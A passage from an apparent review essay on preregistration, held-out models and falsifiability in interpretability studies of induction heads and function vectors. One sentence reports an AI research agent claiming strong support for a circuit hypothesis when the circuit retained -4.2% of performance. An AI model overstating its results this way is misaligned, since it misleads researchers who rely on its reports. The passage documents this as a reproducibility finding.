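These results are good evidence about how induction heads form, mostly in small models. They provide little evidence about how much a trained model relies on such heads for few-shot tasks.

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, worked on function vectors. Nadaf listed an expected accuracy range for each of 12 tasks before running any experiments, then added the vectors to prompts without examples in six models. Many of the ranges were far too low:

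| Task | Expected accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 35–55% | 82–98% |
| Plural | 30–50% | 85–100% |
| First letter of a word | 5–20% | 36–78% |
| Capitalise a word | 0–5% | 3–87% |
| Reverse a word | 0–8% | 3–39% |

Nadaf says the last of these models behaved as predicted, which is hard to accept when it reached 39%. Part of the excess may arise because Nadaf reports the best accuracy over all layers and strengths. Failed predictions like these raise less suspicion of backdating than successful ones do, because a researcher has little reason to invent a wrong forecast.

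The study also shows why a registration needs exact wording. Nadaf compared the vectors with the logit lens, a method that decodes a model's intermediate activations as if they were its final output. The hypothesis in the abstract is that the lens would fail wherever the vectors failed, so there should be no cases where the lens finds the answer but the vector does not work. In the introduction, however, Nadaf reports having expected such cases. There were three among 72 combinations of task and model, and ten of the opposite kind, where the vector worked but the lens did not find the answer. The ten cases contradict the idea that the two methods succeed and fail together, but the rarity of the other kind counts for the abstract's version of the hypothesis and against the introduction's.

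### Predictions for models that do not exist yet

Anyone can download a public model and run an experiment on it before registering a prediction. To get around this, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers develop their method on current models, register it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and run the confirmatory test on the first eligible model released after registration.

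Researchers who use language models to label data can keep changing the prompt until they get the answer they want. Thomas and colleagues studied this problem using two tasks with known answers. In one, models had to identify AI-written reviews among scientific reviews from 2020, which were presumably all written by people. In the other, models judged which of two days of meals had fewer calories, where neither day should have had an advantage. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. When a combination produced a false result on one model, it did not produce one on the next model 73.9% of the time in the first task and 72.7% in the second.

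They also followed their own advice and registered the experiment on AsPredicted on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model to appear was xAI's Grok 4.20. Six of the seven combinations that had produced false results on the previous model failed on Grok.

Roughly a quarter of false results still carry over. In the earlier example with 20 analyses to choose from, an account that passed had a 0.28 probability of being true. If a true account has an 80% chance of passing again on an unreleased model and a false one has a 27% chance, a second pass raises that probability to 0.54. If a false account had only a 5% chance of passing again, the probability would rise to 0.86. New models are not completely independent of old ones, so one success on a new model is helpful but not conclusive.

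Thomas and colleagues studied only model outputs, but the method would also suit experiments on attention heads. Eligible models would need downloadable weights. A team might commit to testing the first base model with 5 to 15 billion parameters from a developer whose models it has never used, excluding models built from older ones. It would also have to say what to do if the new model has an unusual architecture. Thomas and colleagues recommend fixing in advance the criteria for abandoning a model and moving to the next. For attention heads, the validity checks in the sample registration could serve as these criteria, provided the team reports every model it skips.

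### Objections and replies

A preregistration only has to cover the final test, so researchers can explore before writing one. Much research on model internals is exploratory, and a plan fixed from the start might stop researchers from following up what they notice. Nobody could have registered Olah's discovery of the bump in training loss, for example. *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) lists eight registered predictions with mixed results. One failed, and the revised explanation led to a numerical forecast for a different dataset. The forecast was fixed before that run began, and it was correct. Some exploratory projects never reach a claim definite enough to test, and registration is of little use to them.

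A second objection is that dates in a repository are weak proof. Git, the software that most repositories use, lets users set the date of a saved version, and owners can rewrite the history. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) replies that any tampering with a plan would be visible in the repository's history, though that is true only if someone else has an earlier copy. Filing the plan or its hash with a registry solves this easily. But a registry cannot prove that the team had not already run the experiment in private. If the experiment is an ablation that takes an afternoon on a public model, readers have to trust the researchers on this, unless the model was released after they registered the plan.

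Researchers can also choose easy predictions. Three of McCann's four tests could hardly fail on the original model, and one of Agarwal and colleagues' predictions for Llama required only that two layers push towards the written sign on average. A high pass rate may therefore mean that the tests were easy. The best remedy is to register what a rival account predicts, or how often the test would pass by chance. Li and Sreedhar, for example, found that the more they altered the training text, the more completely the model lost the rule. They point out that four results would fall in the right order by chance one time in 24, so the perfect ordering is only modest evidence by itself.

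Finally, researchers need pilot runs to find bugs and set sensible pass marks, but a pilot on the test model can reveal the result, and they would then be describing it rather than predicting it. Dong left trial runs out of the analysis, and Li and Sreedhar trained models from three extra seeds that they have not yet examined. New seeds don't help much when the claim is about language models in general, since they stay within one model family. The team studying Delta should run its pilots on Pythia or Llama, publish the results with the registration, and not test any Delta model, even the smallest, until the plan is public.

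## How often these standards are met

Nobody appears to have counted how many papers on in-context learning preregister their predictions or test them on held-out models. The same appears to be true of interpretability, the field that tries to explain how AI models produce their outputs. Researchers have surveyed some related practices, such as how papers evaluate explanations and whether their code runs.

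### Surveys of papers and code

The largest survey is by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*. They had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 interpretability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. They also answered a random sample of 25 question-paper pairs by hand, and agreed with Gemini on 22. By Gemini's count, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test whether explanations were faithful to the model being explained, and 11% formally defined interpretability or explainability. About 19% were mainly about mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal parts. None of the 20 questions was about when researchers fixed a prediction or whether they tested it on a new model.

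Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, examined 30 mechanistic interpretability projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. They built an AI evaluator that reran each project's code, and had human experts go through the same checklist. More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure. A missing software package was enough to count as a failure, so this doesn't mean that 90% of the findings were false. Some failures were more serious. One AI agent concluded that its results strongly supported a hypothesis about a circuit, although the circuit had retained −4.2% of the model's performance.

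One checklist item comes close to the question of timing. Bai and colleagues compared each project's plan with its code, which can reveal that someone quietly replaced the planned method with one that gave better results. Seven of the 30 projects failed this check. But the human projects often had no separate plan, so Bai and colleagues extracted one from the finished paper, which can't show whether the plan changed during the project. The evaluator also tried to apply each finding to a new model. The human experts thought some attempts were too shallow, for example when the evaluator checked only whether early layers had a similar function in both models.

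### An audit of ten papers

Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten mechanistic papers in May 2026 in *Position*, which is unrelated to the other paper with that short title. The audit focused on identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for an experiment to show that a particular part of a model causes a behaviour. For example, a researcher who inserts an activation from one prompt into another and sees the answer change is assuming that the insertion did not activate a parallel route that the model normally doesn't use.

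Lin and Liu chose the papers to cover four kinds of research: circuits, sparse autoencoders, probing, and causal abstraction (matching a network to a simpler causal model). None of the ten is mainly about in-context learning. A single coder read each paper and recorded four things:

| What the coder looked for | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explicit causal claim in the abstract, with its basis | 0 | 2 (claim without a basis) | 8 (claim only implied) |
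| A section on identification assumptions | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| A test that could have shown the claim to be false | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| A good score on some measure treated as proof of cause | 5 | 3 | 2 |

These figures don't measure how common the habits are, as Lin and Liu acknowledge. They picked influential papers and recent advances, so nobody knows how well the ten represent the rest. The two papers in the last row that avoided the mistake were both written to expose problems with existing methods, so a sample without such critiques might have included no paper that avoided it. Even if Lin and Liu had drawn ten papers at random and found no section on assumptions in any of them, the true share of papers with one could still have been as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

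Lin and Liu extended the audit to 30 papers with two coders, and one author then recoded 20 of them. Neither the coders nor the author found a paper with a section on identification assumptions. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue, and an abstract would rarely show whether the paper has such a section, so these results add almost nothing to the evidence from the original ten papers. Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers as treating a good score as proof of cause, depending on how they resolved disagreements between the coders. The coders agreed only 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions.

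The audit also did not record when anyone made a prediction. A team can preregister an ablation without stating its causal assumptions, or state them carefully in a paper written after seeing the results. The third row is the most relevant to advance prediction, but an experiment could refute a claim even if nobody wrote down the expected result in advance.

### The criticism of 2020 and what has changed

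Complaints about weak tests are older than most research on in-context learning. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that the field relied too much on intuition and attractive pictures and too little on hypotheses that experiments could refute. One of their examples was saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its decision. They warned that inspecting such pictures can become "a Rorschach test for a researcher". In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues had found that many saliency methods gave nearly the same map after the network's weights were reset to random values. Those maps could not have depended much on what the network had learned, but they looked convincing because they picked out edges, which people also notice.

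In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) judge that causal and mechanistic research has improved somewhat by stating falsifiable hypotheses more often, though they call these only weakly to moderately falsifiable. Several problems remain. Changing one internal feature often affects several behaviours, the same change may not work on similar inputs, and different features can seem to explain the same behaviour equally well.

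Lee and colleagues also rated four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. None met all three standards. Probing came closest, with a "yes" for reproducibility and a "maybe" for the other two, while attention-based explanations failed all three. Lee and colleagues were judging methods, not counting papers, and they did not include ablation, which produced much of the evidence on induction heads and function vectors.

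### The main studies of in-context learning

The table below applies the four questions to some of the main claims about in-context learning. "Not stated" means the paper does not address the point.

| Study and claim | When was it fixed? | What had the authors seen? | Would a rival account predict otherwise? | Were all outcomes reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues: induction heads cause the early jump | After they noticed the jump | The jump in one model; how many others, not stated | Not clearly | No, they left some experiments out |
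| Olsson and colleagues: smeared keys bring the jump to one-layer models | Before the run, by their account | No jump in ordinary one-layer models | One rival would | No; whether they tried other architectures, not stated |
| Todd and colleagues: function vectors can be added and subtracted | Formula fixed, no pass mark | The vectors they combined | Yes, if vectors do not combine | Mixed results on eight tasks |
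| Shen and colleagues: order would not matter under gradient descent | Follows from the theory | Earlier evidence that order matters | Yes | Includes some results in the theory's favour |
| Falck and colleagues: a Bayesian learner's predictions would not drift | Follows from the theory | Little could be adjusted to fit | Yes | Short and long continuations |
| Yin and Steinhardt: function-vector heads matter more for few-shot accuracy | Exclusion apparently added after the first ablations | Ablations without exclusion | Yes | Both sets of ablations |
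| Şahin and colleagues: tasks with new answers do not need strong induction heads | Rival hypothesis public since 2022; choice of main test, not stated | Yin and Steinhardt's results | Yes | Both tests and some failed variants |
| Aoyama and colleagues: a law for when induction heads form | Fitted after the runs | All 35 models | In some settings | Includes misses at long contexts |
| Bigelow and colleagues: examples and steering add up | Constants fitted to the data | Earlier learning curves | Yes, if the two interact | Includes a model with no clear effect |
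| *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*: some heads help and others hinder | Before the held-out prompts | Other prompts on the same models | Yes, if the roles were accidental | Both methods of removal |
| Nadaf: accuracy ranges for 12 tasks | Before any run, by Nadaf's account | A preliminary study of three tasks | Unclear | Includes failed predictions |
| Dong: when induction begins | Before the six test models | Five Pythia models | Random heads forecast far worse | Six versions of the analysis |
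| Howe: when copying begins | Before the blind runs | 30 earlier runs | Yes, a fixed starting step | Includes a list of failures |

The date matters less for Shen and colleagues and for Falck and colleagues, because the theories they tested were already public and left little to adjust. The forecasts by Nadaf, Dong and Howe are all from 2026, and two of the three are about when induction heads form. None of these studies includes a registered prediction about whether a trained model relies more on induction heads or function-vector heads, the question on which the ablation studies' results differ most.

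Results a researcher has already seen can also affect a forecast that turns out wrong. Two of the three tasks in the preliminary study before Nadaf's had almost completely failed, which may help explain why so many of Nadaf's predicted ranges were too low.

The last column depends on what researchers disclosed, so it misses experiments they dropped without mentioning. Howe's list is unusually informative because it gives a reason for each failure, and because four of the entries met conditions that Howe had registered in advance for rejecting a claim. The reasons are post-hoc explanations, although Howe tested two of the resulting repairs on new runs.

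### Six confirmed predictions about induction heads

A looser standard can produce a very different verdict. The website Mechanistic Validity grades claims about model internals using criteria from philosophy, neuroscience, pharmacology and measurement theory. Its *Case Study* on induction heads calls them the strongest mechanistic claim in the field and counts "six independent predictions, six independent confirmations". The site does not record when anyone made each prediction, and the history of the six is mixed:

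| Prediction that the site counts as confirmed | How it arose |
|---|---|
| The head copies the token it attends to | Part of the definition of an induction head |
| The head attends to the token after an earlier occurrence | Part of the definition |
| The head works with a previous-token head | Part of the definition, as the site gives it |
| The head drives in-context learning on repeated text | Later teams tested it after the claim was public |
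| The head emerges suddenly during training | Olah noticed the bump in the loss before connecting it to in-context learning |
| The head appears in many model families | Later teams found such heads after the claim was public |

Finding heads with the first three properties was a real discovery. But once researchers use those properties to identify induction heads, finding the same properties in those heads confirms nothing. The fifth prediction began as a post-hoc explanation. Later experiments could have contradicted only the remaining two predictions.

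The site also describes the evidence as independent because researchers first saw the effect in learning curves and then confirmed it from the weights. But Elhage was an author of both main papers, and the one describing the mechanism came out three months before the one on the learning curves. The researchers may still have noticed the effect in the learning curves first, but the order of publication makes the site's sequence doubtful.

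The two remaining predictions are still good evidence for the claim the site says it is grading, that induction heads copy from repeated sequences. But readers may also apply the top grade to the broader claim that these heads do most in-context learning in large models. The results of Yin and Steinhardt and of Şahin and colleagues count against that broader claim for few-shot tasks.

### Why advance tests are uncommon

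One likely reason is that writing a plan can take longer than running an experiment on a small public model. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) describes two pilot experiments in which the researchers saved their predictions in a dated repository, then ran and judged the tests in about 15 minutes. They had also designed a program to block publication of any result without an earlier plan, but they never connected it, so the date served only as a record.

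Quick experiments are also easy to repeat. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) reports on heads whose removal seemed to harm one task more than an unrelated arithmetic task. Comparing them with random heads gave a p-value of 0.078, weak evidence that the chosen heads differed from random ones. The researchers committed to a single rerun with a sample of 500, and the p-value rose to 0.274. Without the rerun, a reader might have assumed that more data would confirm the first result.

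A second reason is that much of the work is exploratory. Leavitt and Morcos wanted researchers to keep using intuition as a source of hypotheses. A team that is still looking for a hypothesis has nothing to register, but it can register the next stage. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a study of how to score explanations of individual neurons automatically, began with a pilot on 40 neurons. The researchers wrote down the test and three possible conclusions before extending the study to 400. They list later analyses separately and mention a planned follow-up that they did not run.

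Publication incentives probably matter too. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 77% of papers propose a new method, which suggests that researchers expect more credit for inventing a method than for testing an old claim. A registered prediction that fails may also be harder to publish than an exploratory result with a neat explanation. Checking other people's work is also slow. The experts in Bai and colleagues' study spent an average of 2.2 hours on each project, and comparing a paper with its original plan would add to that time.

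A shortage of registries is a weaker explanation, because general ones such as the Open Science Framework already accept plans for this kind of experiment, though few researchers who study model internals seem to use them. Li and Sreedhar, for example, kept their dated predictions in their own repository. How much each reason matters is a guess, because Moshkovitz and colleagues' questionnaire for researchers did not cover preregistration.

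### Proposals for auditable research

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, start from a case in which two peer-reviewed papers gave conflicting explanations of the same behaviour. A third paper found that both were partly right, but that differences in method had made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues think a free-form approach suited the field when it was new, but that it now has enough experience to develop standards. They propose three things:

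- a public platform where researchers can keep reviewing a paper after publication and post replications, failed experiments and partial results
- guidelines that the community develops from what works on the platform
- a system that traces each claim back to the experiments, assumptions and other claims it depends on

The third idea, a record linking each claim to its measure, would have been useful in the dispute over induction heads. Readers would have found it harder to mistake evidence about token-loss difference for evidence about few-shot accuracy, and easier to see which later claims needed rechecking once the two measures diverged. Lan and colleagues warn that following guidelines does not prove a study is sound, and they want the guidelines to remain open to revision.

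Lin and Liu propose that authors who make causal claims should list their assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how their conclusions would change if it were false. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends five steps: define the behaviour and the criteria for success, choose baselines, apply the method with different settings, evaluate the result on five dimensions, and report the results for all five, including unfavourable ones. It warns that the full evaluation may require too many resources for large studies.

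The procedure would deal with selective reporting and requires setting the criteria before the experiment. But none of the five steps requires a dated copy of those criteria, so a team could revise them after seeing the results and still appear to have followed the procedure. Filing the first step with a registry would solve this with almost no extra work.

### Practical use as a test

Moshkovitz and colleagues would rather the field judged explanations by how well they help people with practical tasks, such as finding faults in a model. They criticize methods that are presented as useful to particular people, and exempt research whose main aim is scientific understanding. Most work on induction heads and function vectors has that aim.

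Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team made a choice of this kind in March 2025, when it gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) reported negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. Moshkovitz and colleagues also cite studies in which simpler methods steered a model's behaviour better than sparse autoencoders did.

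Practical use shares one of the main advantages of advance prediction, which is that developers cannot fit a tool to data that does not exist yet. For example, a tool that monitors a deployed model has to work on conversations that take place after it is built. But a tool can work even if its developers are wrong about why. In Nadaf's ten cases where a function vector worked but the logit lens found no answer, someone who only wanted the behaviour could use the vector without knowing what computation it triggers.

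Users' opinions of explanation methods are a poor substitute for measuring how well the methods perform. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 people who had used such methods, and 76.5% said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. But 44.1% said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation, and 14.7% had assumed their explanations were correct because the explanations matched their expectations.

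A practical test can also be a test of prediction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines the usefulness of an explanation as

P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

where people predict a model's behaviour on held-out inputs. To apply this to in-context learning, researchers could describe the function-vector account to one group of people and not to another. Both groups would then predict which of a new model's few-shot tasks would suffer most from the removal of certain heads, before anyone ran the ablation.
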